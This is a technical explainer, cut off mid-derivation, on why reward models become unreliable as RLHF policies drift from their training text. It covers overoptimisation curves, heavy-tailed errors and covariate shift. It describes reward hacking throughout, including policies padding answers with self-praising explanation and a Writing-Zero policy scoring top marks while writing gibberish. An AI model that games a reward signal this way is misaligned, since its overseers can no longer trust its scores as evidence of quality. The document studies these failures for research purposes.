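# Reward model reliability when the policy's outputs drift away from the training text

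## What a reward model is and what text it is trained on

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score, which should be higher the more people would like the response. Developers then train a language model to write responses that score highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it suits tasks where nobody can write a formula for success. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) dates its modern form to 2011, when two groups independently proposed inferring an objective from comparisons between behaviours instead of from numerical rewards. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers now often reward correct answers directly. They use reward models for other tasks. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example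 of writing an engaging story, since no program can verify its pace and plot.

A reward model is trained on a fixed set of comparisons, but its scores are then used to train a language model, whose outputs change as a result. The comparisons cover a tiny part of the text a language model can produce, and the reward model has to extrapolate to the rest. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how this extrapolation leads to wrong scores on inputs absent from the reward model's training data. Developers therefore need to know how far to trust the scores on new text and how early they can tell that the scores are no longer reliable.

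### From a starting model to a trained policy

Developers begin with a language model trained on a huge body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). They fine-tune it on examples of good responses to produce the starting model. Next they collect preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same prompt and a label for the better one. The reward model learns from these pairs to score responses. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts a copy of the starting model in small steps so that high-scoring responses become more probable. This copy is called the policy, the reinforcement-learning term for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, which here are responses.

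*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied these steps to a narrow task, summarising Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. People preferred the summaries from its 1.3-billion-parameter policy to the ones the Reddit users wrote for their own posts 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large, fine-tuned on the users' summaries without a reward model, the figure was 43%.

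The reward model is usually a language model too. In the standard design described in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a small extra layer turns the model's internal state at the last token into a single number. Since reward learning and policy training are separate steps, developers can test the reward model before any policy uses it, an advantage that Kaufmann and colleagues point out. But a good test result holds only for text similar to the test text, and at that stage the policy has not yet written the text that the reward model will score during policy training.

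### The Bradley–Terry model

A label gives an order, and the reward model has to produce numbers. Most reward models bridge the gap with a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assigns each item a hidden strength $p$ and sets the probability that item 1 beats item 2 to $p_1/(p_1+p_2)$. With each strength written as $e^{r}$, where $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, this becomes

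$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two responses have equal scores, the predicted probability that either one is preferred is 50%. If the scores differ by 1, the probability for the higher-scoring response is $1/(1+e^{-1})\approx 0.73$. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 4 gives 98%.

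Training minimises the average of the following loss over the dataset, where $y_w$ is the response that the label prefers and $y_l$ is the other one:

$$L=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big).$$

The loss is $-\ln 0.73\approx 0.31$ if the preferred response scores 1 point higher than the other, and about 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower. The slope of the loss with respect to the score gap has size $1-P$, where $P$ is the probability the model assigns to the labelled order, so pairs that the model already orders correctly with high confidence have little effect on it.

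*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) explains that the formula assumes each response to a prompt has one fixed, true utility, and that annotators' choices depart from it only through random noise with a logistic distribution. These assumptions fit badly when two groups of people have consistently different tastes, because the model has to treat their disagreement as noise. The labels are also relative, so, as Lambert notes, the preferred response in a pair may itself be wrong if the alternative was worse.

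Only the gap between scores enters the loss. Add any number $c(x)$ to the score of every response to prompt $x$, and it cancels:

$$\sigma\big([r(x,y_w)+c(x)]-[r(x,y_l)+c(x)]\big)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big).$$

Adding a constant to every score for a prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so scores of 2 and 1 produce the same loss as scores of 102 and 101. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, states this as a proposition. The constant can differ from one prompt to the next. Researchers choose a zero point after training. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries averaged 0, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, shifted theirs so that the starting model averaged 0. A single shift sets the overall average but doesn't remove the differences between the prompts'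 constants that arose in training.

Raw scores can't be reliably compared across prompts. A response that scores 3 on one prompt need not be better than a response that scores 1 on another, and an average score can change merely because the mix of prompts changed. Policy training still works because it only compares responses to the same prompt.

### Three meanings of "human preference data"

The phrase can mean that people wrote the text, ranked it, or both. This difference matters a lot when asking how reliable a reward model is on unfamiliar text.

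In some public preference collections, people wrote both responses in each pair. The responses come from forums such as Reddit and Stack Exchange, and readers' votes replace an annotator's choice. One such collection, Stanford Human Preferences, contains 385,000 pairs, according to *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025). A reward model trained on preferences only from such pairs first receives model-written responses when it starts scoring them.

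Other collections mix human and model text. The early and much-cited dataset behind Stiennon and colleagues' final reward models contains 64,709 comparisons. Of these, 28,242 (44%) compare a summary by the post's author with one by a model, and the rest compare two model summaries. The team also gathered data in rounds, and about 37% of all comparisons include at least one summary from a system already optimised against an earlier reward model, so the dataset contains a good deal of drifted text.

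In the third kind, models write both responses and people rank them. HelpSteer3-Preference is a recent large example, with 40,476 pairs. Wang and colleagues took prompts from logs of real chatbot conversations, had two models from a pool of 17 answer each one, and asked three to five people to compare the answers on a six-point scale. They kept the three judgements that agreed best and discarded the pair if even those were far apart, so the remaining labels are less noisy than ordinary human judgements. MultiPref is smaller but keeps four annotations for every pair. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that MultiPref has 10,461 distinct responses to 5,323 prompts, with 227 crowdworkers.

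In 2025 and 2026, reward models are usually trained on pairs of model-written responses, and people no longer supply all the labels. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a reward model trained on 82,000 pairs. About 50,000 come from HelpSteer3 and its predecessor HelpSteer2. The developers generated others by having a stronger model write a deliberately bad response and a weaker model a good one, so that the reward model could not succeed by recognising the stronger writer. *TaP* (2025) uses at least five language models, instead of human annotators, to label each pair. *RightDiff* (November 2026) draws on four public sources, including HelpSteer3 and the Skywork collection, which combines pairs from several older datasets. Labels from models bring their own biases. Wang and colleagues point out that GPT-4, which labelled several popular datasets, tends to favour its own responses and those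 of models trained to imitate it.

All of this describes public data. The leading companies' practice is much harder to see. Lambert writes in the September 2026 edition of the book that the balance between human and AI labels used for the latest models is unknown.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) formally sets out the textbook pipeline, in which the starting model writes both responses in every pair. The reward model is therefore trained on the kind of text the policy produces at the start of its own training. Public datasets lack this match. For example, the 17 models that wrote the responses in HelpSteer3-Preference were popular in August 2024, so a developer who uses the data to train a newer policy has a mismatch before the first training step. Lambert describes a working assumption among practitioners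 that the best comparisons are on-policy, meaning that the current policy or a closely related model wrote the responses.

### Prompt shift, response shift and accuracy

Text can become unfamiliar to a reward model through changes in the prompts or the responses. In prompt shift, the prompts come from a different source than in training, as when a model for English summaries starts to receive legal questions. In response shift, only the responses do. Policy training almost inevitably causes response shift, because the policy's answers change while the prompts usually come from the same pool. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, separated the two experimentally by translating only the prompts, only the responses, or both.

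The basic measure in such tests is accuracy, the share of pairs that the reward model orders as the label does:

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[r(x_i,y_{w,i})>r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big].$$

Random guessing gives 50% accuracy. The practical ceiling is well below 100% because people disagree about which output is better. In the summarisation project of Stiennon and colleagues, the researchers agreed with one another on 73% of comparisons, and the labellers agreed with the researchers on 77%. Accuracy also ignores the size of the gap between the two scores, so ranking a pair wrongly by 0.01 counts the same as ranking it wrongly by 5, although the larger error would influence a policy much more. Calibration, meaning whether the reward model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, needs a separate measurement.

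### Best-of-n and the KL penalty

The simplest way to use a reward model leaves the language model untouched. In best-of-n sampling, the developer draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. This already produces a new distribution of text, and its distance from the original has a standard measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right],$$

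where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\pi$ the policy. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Identical models are 0 nats apart; at 3 nats, a typical response from the policy is about $e^3\approx 20$ times as probable under the policy as under the starting model. For best-of-n the divergence is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, which comes to 1.2 nats for n = 8 and only 5.2 for n = 512. Gao and colleagues had to go to n = 60,000 to reach about 10.

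Reinforcement learning can travel much further, so developers commonly charge the policy for distance. Stiennon and colleagues trained theirs on

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}.$$

The second term is called the KL penalty because its average over the policy's responses is $\beta$ times the KL divergence. The paper includes it to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a single style of answer and to keep the responses close to those in the reward model's training data. With $\beta=0.05$, a response that has become 20 times as probable loses 0.15 points of score.

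The KL penalty discourages drift without capping it, so a large enough gain in score will outweigh it. Small changes in the penalty coefficient $\beta$ also have a large effect on drift. Three of the team's runs against the same reward model, with $\beta$ values of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05, ended at KL divergences of 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats, respectively.

### A reward model in place of people

Finding out when a policy's high scores stop meaning high quality requires judging its responses at many points during training, and human judgements are expensive. Gao and colleagues used a second reward model instead of people. They treated the scores from this "gold" model, which had 6 billion parameters, as the true measure of quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of model-written responses, always preferring the one it scored higher, and the researchers trained smaller reward models of 3 million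 to 3 billion parameters on 90% of those labels. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked the scores from both the smaller models and the gold model.

This setup gives the true score of any response at almost no cost, which allows experiments that would be too expensive to run with people. One experiment compared policies trained with and without the KL penalty. At a given distance from the starting model, both had about the same gold score, so in this setting the penalty did no more than stopping the training early would have done. The researchers caution that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

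The setup measures how well a small reward model imitates its labeller, the gold model. Gao and colleagues state that it doesn't measure a second gap, between what labellers choose and what people actually want, as when a labeller picks an answer that merely looks right. The gold model's labels are also perfectly consistent, unlike those of real annotators. The two models have similar architectures and pretraining, so they may share errors that a person would not make. The gold model was itself trained on a limited range of text, yet the experiment treats its scores as correct even when a policy drifts beyond that range. The results are therefore most reliable as evidence about direction, such as whether quality starts to fall while the score keeps rising, a pattern Stiennon and colleagues had already observed with human labellers. The exact distance a policy can drift before human judges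 would see quality fall cannot be determined from a gold reward model.

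## How optimisation finds the reward model's errors

High scores can stop indicating high quality because of two effects, which explanations often merge. As a policy trains, it begins to write text unlike the reward model's training data, and the scores become unreliable there. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives this usual account and attributes the shift to strong optimisation. Optimisation also favours high scores, and the highest-scoring responses include a disproportionate share that the reward model overrates. This second effect can occur even when the text is familiar, so a developer who watches only for strange-looking responses can miss it.

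### Why the top scorers are overrated

The score of a response can be written as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is its true quality and $X$ is the reward model's error. Even if the error averages zero for responses picked at random, it averages more than zero for responses picked for their high scores, since a large positive error is one way to get a high score. Economists call this the winner's curse, because the highest bidder in an auction has usually overestimated the value of the prize, even if the bids are right on average.

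Gao and colleagues give the size of the effect for the simplest case, in which quality and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution:

$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid U=u]=\mathbb{E}[V]+\big(u-\mathbb{E}[U]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(X)}.$$

If the reward model's error has the same variance as true quality, a response that scores 2 points above average is expected to be only 1 point better than average, and the other point is error. Selecting for high scores still helps, because expected quality rises half as fast as the score. For quality to fall, the errors have to be less regular, for instance by clustering among the highest scores.

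In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) tested how selecting responses with a flawed reward model affects their quality. They generated 60,000 responses to a single summarisation prompt with one small language model and scored them with a reward model. They then defined true quality as equal to the score except among the highest-scoring responses, where quality fell as the score rose. As n grew, the quality of the best-of-n response first rose and then fell. The pool of responses never changed, so selection alone caused the drop. When the errors affected the top 5% of scores, a rule that picks high scorers with some randomness did 10% better than plain best-of-n from about n = 50. The researchers chose where to put the errors, so the experiment shows that selection can lower quality, but not how often real reward models err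 in this way.

### A flaw in one response out of a thousand

Suppose that 0.1% of the starting model's responses contain some flaw, such as a closing paragraph that praises the answer, and that the reward model scores these responses above everything else. A single draw avoids the flaw with probability $1-p$, where $p=0.001$, and n independent draws all avoid it with probability $(1-p)^n$. Best-of-n returns a flawed response whenever at least one turns up, so

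$$P(\text{flawed})=1-(1-p)^n.$$

This gives 6.2% for n = 64 and 63% for n = 1,000.

The KL divergence stays modest throughout. To derive the best-of-n formula given earlier, let $u$ be the share of the starting model's responses that score no higher than a given response. For a random response from the starting model, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. The highest of n draws falls below $u$ with probability $u^n$, so its density is $nu^{n-1}$. The starting density is 1, which makes $nu^{n-1}$ also the ratio of the new probability to the old one. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the selected responses gives

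$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\!\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du=\log n+(n-1)\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log u\,du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n},$$

because the last integral equals $-1/n$. The result is 3.2 nats for n = 64 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. Two of Stiennon and colleagues' three reinforcement-learning runs went further than that.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is an upper bound on the true divergence. It is close to exact only if the same response is unlikely to turn up twice among the n draws. If a model has two equally likely responses, the true divergence cannot exceed $\log 2\approx0.69$ nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula works well for ordinary chatbot responses because any particular long answer is very improbable.

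This flaw would barely affect a routine accuracy test. Only about 0.2% of random pairs from the starting model contain a flawed response, so the flaw can lower accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. If the starting model wrote 50,000 training pairs, the reward model's training data would include about 100 flawed responses. The reward model could still overrate the flaw, perhaps because the labellers liked it too.

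Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty amplifies the flaw in a similar way. The policy that exactly maximises the penalised score multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the response's score and $\beta$ is the penalty coefficient, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose the flawed responses score 8 points higher than the others, which all tie. The flawed responses then make up 5% of that policy's output when $\beta$ is 2, and 75% when $\beta$ is 1.

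Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, give the general rule for this ideal policy $\pi$. Its change in true quality is a covariance over the starting model's own responses:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[V]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[V]=\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\!\left(V,\ \frac{e^{r/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{r/\beta}]}\right).$$

Lowering $\beta$ puts more weight on the highest scores. If the responses with those scores are bad enough, the covariance turns negative and the policy becomes worse than the starting model. Real training only approaches this ideal policy, and it can't reinforce a flaw until the policy has sampled it. But if a flaw appears in 0.1% of the starting model's responses, a run that samples 100,000 responses will include it about 100 times, even if the policy never changes.

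### The overoptimisation curves of 2022

Gao and colleagues measured the combined result of selection and unfamiliar text. They optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against reward models of different sizes, mostly without a KL penalty, and plotted the gold reward model's score against $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$. Two simple curves fitted the results, one for best-of-n and one for reinforcement learning:

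$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d).$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ differ between the methods, but in both, $a$ controls the early climb and $b$ the later decline. Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at $d=a/(2b)$ for best-of-n and at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ for reinforcement learning.

The best-of-n curve returns to the starting model's quality at twice the peak's $d$, or four times its KL divergence. If the peak lies at 6 nats, or about n = 1,100, the return would take 24 nats and some 70 billion samples per prompt. That is impractical with best-of-n, but reinforcement learning can reach such distances. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results at n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at $d=0$, so it can't hold for very small distances.

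Larger reward models withstood optimisation better. Between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, $b$ shrank smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of the parameter count. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons had no effect. The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but the quality of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

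Reinforcement learning took far more KL divergence from the starting model than best-of-n did to improve quality, and also far more before quality fell. Best-of-n searches close to the starting model, while each reinforcement-learning step builds on the previous one. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL divergence to compare how hard different methods have optimised.

They attribute the decline mainly to unfamiliar text, reasoning that independent, normally distributed errors can slow the rise in quality but can't reverse it. They allow that errors with a different distribution could be responsible. Khalaf and colleagues showed that this is a serious possibility by producing the same rise and fall from a fixed pool of responses. The curves measure how much quality is lost, but not how much of the loss is due to each cause.

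### What later work confirmed and revised

The rise and fall also appears in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to methods that train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements to measure quality. The curve had half the error of a parabola in KL. A parabola in $d$ fitted about as well as the curve, so the evidence supports the general shape more than the exact formula.

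Khalaf and colleagues proved that, for any bounded measure of true quality, the best-of-n curve has at most one turning point. A developer with true-quality labels for a sample of responses can therefore search for the best n. The theorem also allows quality to improve steadily, decline steadily, or fall and then rise, although Khalaf and colleagues describe reward hacking as inevitable.

Noisy labels can make quality peak much earlier. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites a 2023 experiment by Dubois and colleagues in which 25% of the labels were wrong, about the rate at which human annotators disagree. Quality fell once n exceeded 16, which corresponds to a KL divergence of only 1.8 nats.

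Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the amount of training data affects the results. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They labelled 300,000 pairs with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model, then trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of those pairs. For each reward model, they raised n to as much as 8,192 on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold score. This peak grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of training pairs. Increasing $M$ from 600 to 300,000 doubles $\log M$, which raises its square root by only 40%.

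For the smallest reward model, $\sqrt{\log M}$ and $\log M$ fit almost equally well, explaining 99.2% and 99.0% of the variation in the peak. $\sqrt{M}$ (80.3%) and $M$ (57.1%) fit much worse. Under either of the better formulas, each further improvement in the peak takes several times as much data as the last.

Their theory also links the amount of data to how far a policy should go. The gain in true quality can't exceed

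$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2qM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the KL budget, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true quality and $q$ is the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt. Once $K$ passes roughly $\log(qM)$, further optimisation relies on distinctions that the data can't support. By this rule, ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats. The theory treats the quality of every response as an independent draw from a normal distribution, so a comparison carries no information about responses outside it. Real reward models do generalise, which makes the rule a guide to how the budget should grow and a poor source for its exact value. The experiments used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses, with no trained policies and no human labels.

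Monteiro Paes and colleagues dispute that the achievable score grows with the square root of KL. They prove that the ideal policy's gain in the score it optimises is exactly $\beta$ times the sum of the two KL divergences between the policy and the starting model, one in each direction. For normally distributed scores, this gain reduces to $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, where $\sigma$ is now the standard deviation of the score, so the two results agree. The correction matters for other score distributions.

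On a safety task and a summarisation task, best-of-n came close to the computed limit, while PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, fell well short. This fits the 2022 finding that reinforcement learning yields less improvement per nat.

A KL value that is safe for one policy may be unsafe for another. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) studied a training method that rewards randomness in the policy's output instead of closeness to the starting model. At similar KL values, a 2.8-billion-parameter policy was severely overoptimised, while policies with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters showed no immediate collapse. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, saw near-identical peaks for their two policy sizes.

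### Heavy-tailed errors and the limits of a KL penalty

The bound $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ explains why limiting KL normally helps. If scores follow a normal distribution, a policy that stays close to the starting model can raise its average score only a little, whether by real improvement or by exploiting errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that staying close can fail to limit the score gain if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-ct}$ as $t$ grows.

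Their proof builds a policy that exploits extreme scores. Take all responses that score above some very high $t$, let $Q(t)$ be their total probability under the starting model, and raise that probability to $c/t$. The average score rises by at least about $c$, because a share $c/t$ of responses now scores more than $t$. The cost in KL is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{Q(t)}.$$

With heavy tails, $\log(1/Q(t))$ grows more slowly than $t$, so the cost shrinks towards zero as $t$ increases while the gain stays at $c$.

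Suppose the starting model's outputs score above $t$ with probability $Q(t)=t^{-3}$, and the policy raises that probability to $c/t$, with $c=10$. At $t=1{,}000$, the probability rises from one in a billion to 1%, which adds at least 10 points to the average score and requires a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the starting model. At $t=1{,}000{,}000$, the same 10 points require only 0.0003 nats. If these high scores are errors, the policy behaves like the starting model almost all the time, occasionally produces a worthless response, and gets a high average score with no gain in quality. With normally distributed scores, $\log(1/Q(t))$ grows like $t^2$, so the required divergence rises with $t$ and the construction fails.

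The result requires that errors be heavy-tailed among the starting model's responses and that true quality not be. It proves only that such policies exist, and training might never find them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a fixed penalty is more likely to increase both the score and the KL divergence. They are more worried about runs that cap KL or steer it towards a target, because a policy can then raise its score more by making its rare exploits more extreme than by improving its typical answers.

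They also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without bound. This can fail if the errors depend on quality, even when they have light tails and average zero at every level of quality. In one of their examples of this, quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the errors have a standard deviation of 2 for responses with quality between −1 and 1 but are zero for all others. Extreme scores come almost entirely from responses in that middle range, so harder selection never gets quality above 1.

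Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, have heavy-tailed scores. The larger model's scores for 16,000 responses from a chat model looked approximately normal. The researchers also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring sequence they found 1% of the time would raise its average score by only about 0.02 points, at a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. This is decent evidence against the catastrophic case for those two models, but both are small by current standards and the search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences.

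If the errors are light-tailed, something else must explain the decline Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suggest that errors and quality are linked, so features that earn undeserved score also make the response worse. The self-praising paragraph in the worked example would be one such feature.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose replacing KL with Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes KL as a limiting case. The version of order 2 is

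$$D_2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\log\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The order-2 Rényi divergence averages the probability ratio before taking the logarithm, so it becomes large when a very rare response becomes much more likely. Raising the probability of a one-in-a-billion event to 1% gives a Rényi divergence of 11.5 nats, but a KL divergence of only 0.15. In tests on scores deliberately made heavy-tailed and on attacks that search for high-scoring token sequences, higher-order Rényi penalties kept the reward model's score and true quality better aligned than a KL penalty did.

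### Writing-Zero: unreadable text with a high benchmark score

In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba describe a failure on a realistic task. They wanted to use reinforcement learning to train a 32-billion-parameter model for creative writing in Chinese. They trained an ordinary reward model on about 200,000 preference pairs, 30,000 of them about writing. They also trained a judge that reads two responses side by side, writes a critique and then scores both. They used the reward model and the judge separately to train two policies each, one from the base model and one from a model that had already had supervised fine-tuning.

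The researchers evaluated the policies on WritingBench, a public benchmark, and on 211 prompts of their own. They scored the responses to their own prompts with a separate reward model trained on annotated responses to those same prompts. Its scores correlated strongly with human judgements.

| Policy | WritingBench | In-house test |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, untrained | 6.89 | 1.23 |
| Base model + ordinary reward model | 8.87 | 2.83 |
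| Base model + critique-writing judge (Writing-Zero) | 8.29 | 3.84 |
| Fine-tuned model | 8.56 | 3.31 |
| Fine-tuned model + ordinary reward model | 8.77 | 3.69 |
| Fine-tuned model + critique-writing judge | 8.68 | 3.93 |

The policy trained from the base model against the ordinary reward model began to produce gibberish early on, and much of its output became unreadable. Yet it scored 8.87 on the public benchmark WritingBench, the highest of any model in the comparison, including DeepSeek-R1 at 8.55. It ranked below every other trained policy on the in-house test. Jia and colleagues crossed out the 8.87 in their results because they thought it was probably a product of reward hacking.

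The policy had also learned to pad its responses. They averaged 1,872 units of length, of which 417 (22%) were superfluous explanation, such as passages on how well the text met the request. Writing-Zero's responses averaged 1,292 units, of which 58 (4%) were superfluous explanation.

Higher accuracy on held-out pairs did not predict better policies. The ordinary reward model ordered 64.7% and 62.8% of pairs correctly on the team's two writing test sets, more than any of the other four judges tested. The critique-writing judge ordered only 57.5% and 54.8% correctly, but the policies trained with it did better on the in-house test.

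This case doesn't isolate the cause of the collapse, because the two judges were used with different reinforcement-learning algorithms, and either the judge or the algorithm could account for part of the difference. The starting point also mattered, since the same ordinary reward model improved the fine-tuned policy from 3.31 to 3.69 on the in-house test. One plausible reason is that the raw base model produces a wider range of odd text, which gives optimisation more errors to find. The human evaluations, on 166 prompts, covered only the fine-tuned model and the two policies trained from it. Evaluators preferred the policy trained with the critique-writing judge to the fine-tuned model 47 times and the reverse 13 times, with 106 ties. They preferred it to the policy trained with the ordinary reward model 28 times and the reverse 18 times, with 120 ties.

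## What covariate-shift theory says about a reward model

Long before RLHF, statisticians had to fit models on one source of inputs and use them on another, for example when a survey reached some kinds of people more than others. They usually assume covariate shift, which means that the distribution of inputs changes but the rule linking inputs to labels stays the same. For a reward model, the input is a prompt with two responses and the label is the response people prefer. Policy training changes the responses, and the theory gives conditions under which the old comparisons are still enough to judge the new responses.

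### When plain training survives the shift

*Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) gives the basic result. It depends on whether the set of all rules that training could produce (the model class) contains the true rule. If it does, plain training converges to the true rule as the data grows, and that rule is also right for new inputs. If it doesn't, plain training converges to the best approximation on the old inputs, which can be a poor approximation on the new ones even with unlimited data.

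Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives a short proof of the favourable case. Suppose people prefer response 1 in some pair with probability $p$, and the reward model predicts $q$. The expected loss on this pair is

$$-p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q)=H(p)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q),$$

where $H(p)$ is the unavoidable loss from people's disagreement. The KL term is zero if $q=p$ and positive otherwise. So the true rule has the lowest possible loss on every single pair, and therefore the lowest average loss on any mix of pairs. If the class lacks the true rule, training has to accept errors somewhere, and the mix of pairs determines where.

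Suppose quality rises by 1 point per 100 words up to 300 words and then falls at the same rate, and the reward model can only score a response by multiplying its length by a constant. If the starting model writes responses of 100 to 300 words, training on them gives a constant of +1 point per 100 words, which ranks them perfectly. If the policy then learns to write 300 to 500 words, the same reward model ranks every pair in the wrong order. More comparisons of short responses would not correct this, because the constant already fits them.

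A more flexible reward model could represent the rise and the fall, but it would still need some responses over 300 words to learn the fall. The favourable case therefore also requires old data that pins down the true rule. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, state this condition explicitly and work out the cost of a shift for finite datasets. With $n$ examples, the excess loss on new inputs is roughly

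$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}\big(\mathcal I_{\text{new}}\,\mathcal I_{\text{old}}^{-1}\big)}{n},$$

where each $\mathcal I$ is a Fisher information matrix, a measure of how much inputs from that source reveal about each parameter. The loss is large when the new inputs depend heavily on parameters that the old inputs barely reveal. Ge and colleagues prove that no method using only the old labelled data can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

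One of their examples, logistic regression, is close to a reward model. If the score is a weighted sum of features, the Bradley–Terry model is a logistic regression on the difference between two responses' features. With $d$ features, $n$ training comparisons, and new inputs shifted a distance $r$ in a direction irrelevant to the label, the excess loss grows like $(d+r^2)/n$. For 1,000 features and $r=100$, it is 11 times as large as without the shift. Training never gives the irrelevant direction a weight of exactly zero, and a large shift magnifies the effect of the remaining weight. A policy that pushes a harmless stylistic habit far beyond its usual range could gain undeserved reward in the same way. The proof covers only datasets larger than about $d^4(1+r^6)$, which exceeds a trillion comparisons for 1,000 features, though Ge and colleagues say this threshold may be much too high.

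Researchers disagree about whether large models can represent the true rule. Ge and colleagues argue that such models are expressive enough to do so approximately. Ackermann and colleagues assume that the human rule generally lies outside what the model can represent. Their assumption is safer for reward models, because the Bradley–Terry formula restricts which preferences a model can fit, however big the network is. Under the formula, odds multiply. If people prefer A to B at 2 to 1 and B to C at 2 to 1, they must prefer A to C at 4 to 1, or 80% of the time. If annotators with different tastes choose A over C only 60% of the time, no set of scores fits all three comparisons. The best compromise then depends on how often each pair occurs, which depends on the policy that writes the responses.

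It is less clear how much this matters in a very large network. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) points out that most theory covers model classes that contain the true rule, and that systematic studies of misspecified, over-parameterised models are missing.

### Reweighting the old comparisons

For the unfavourable case, Shimodaira proposes weighting each training example. With enough data, the best weight is the density ratio, which makes the old examples count as if they came from the new source.

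Ackermann and colleagues apply this to policy training. Let $L_\pi(\theta)$ be the expected loss of a reward model with parameters $\theta$ on pairs written by the current policy $\pi$. Plain training on pairs from the starting model $\pi_0$ converges to the parameters $\theta_{\text{old}}$ that minimise $L_{\pi_0}$. Policy training needs the parameters $\theta_{\text{new}}$ that minimise $L_\pi$. By definition,

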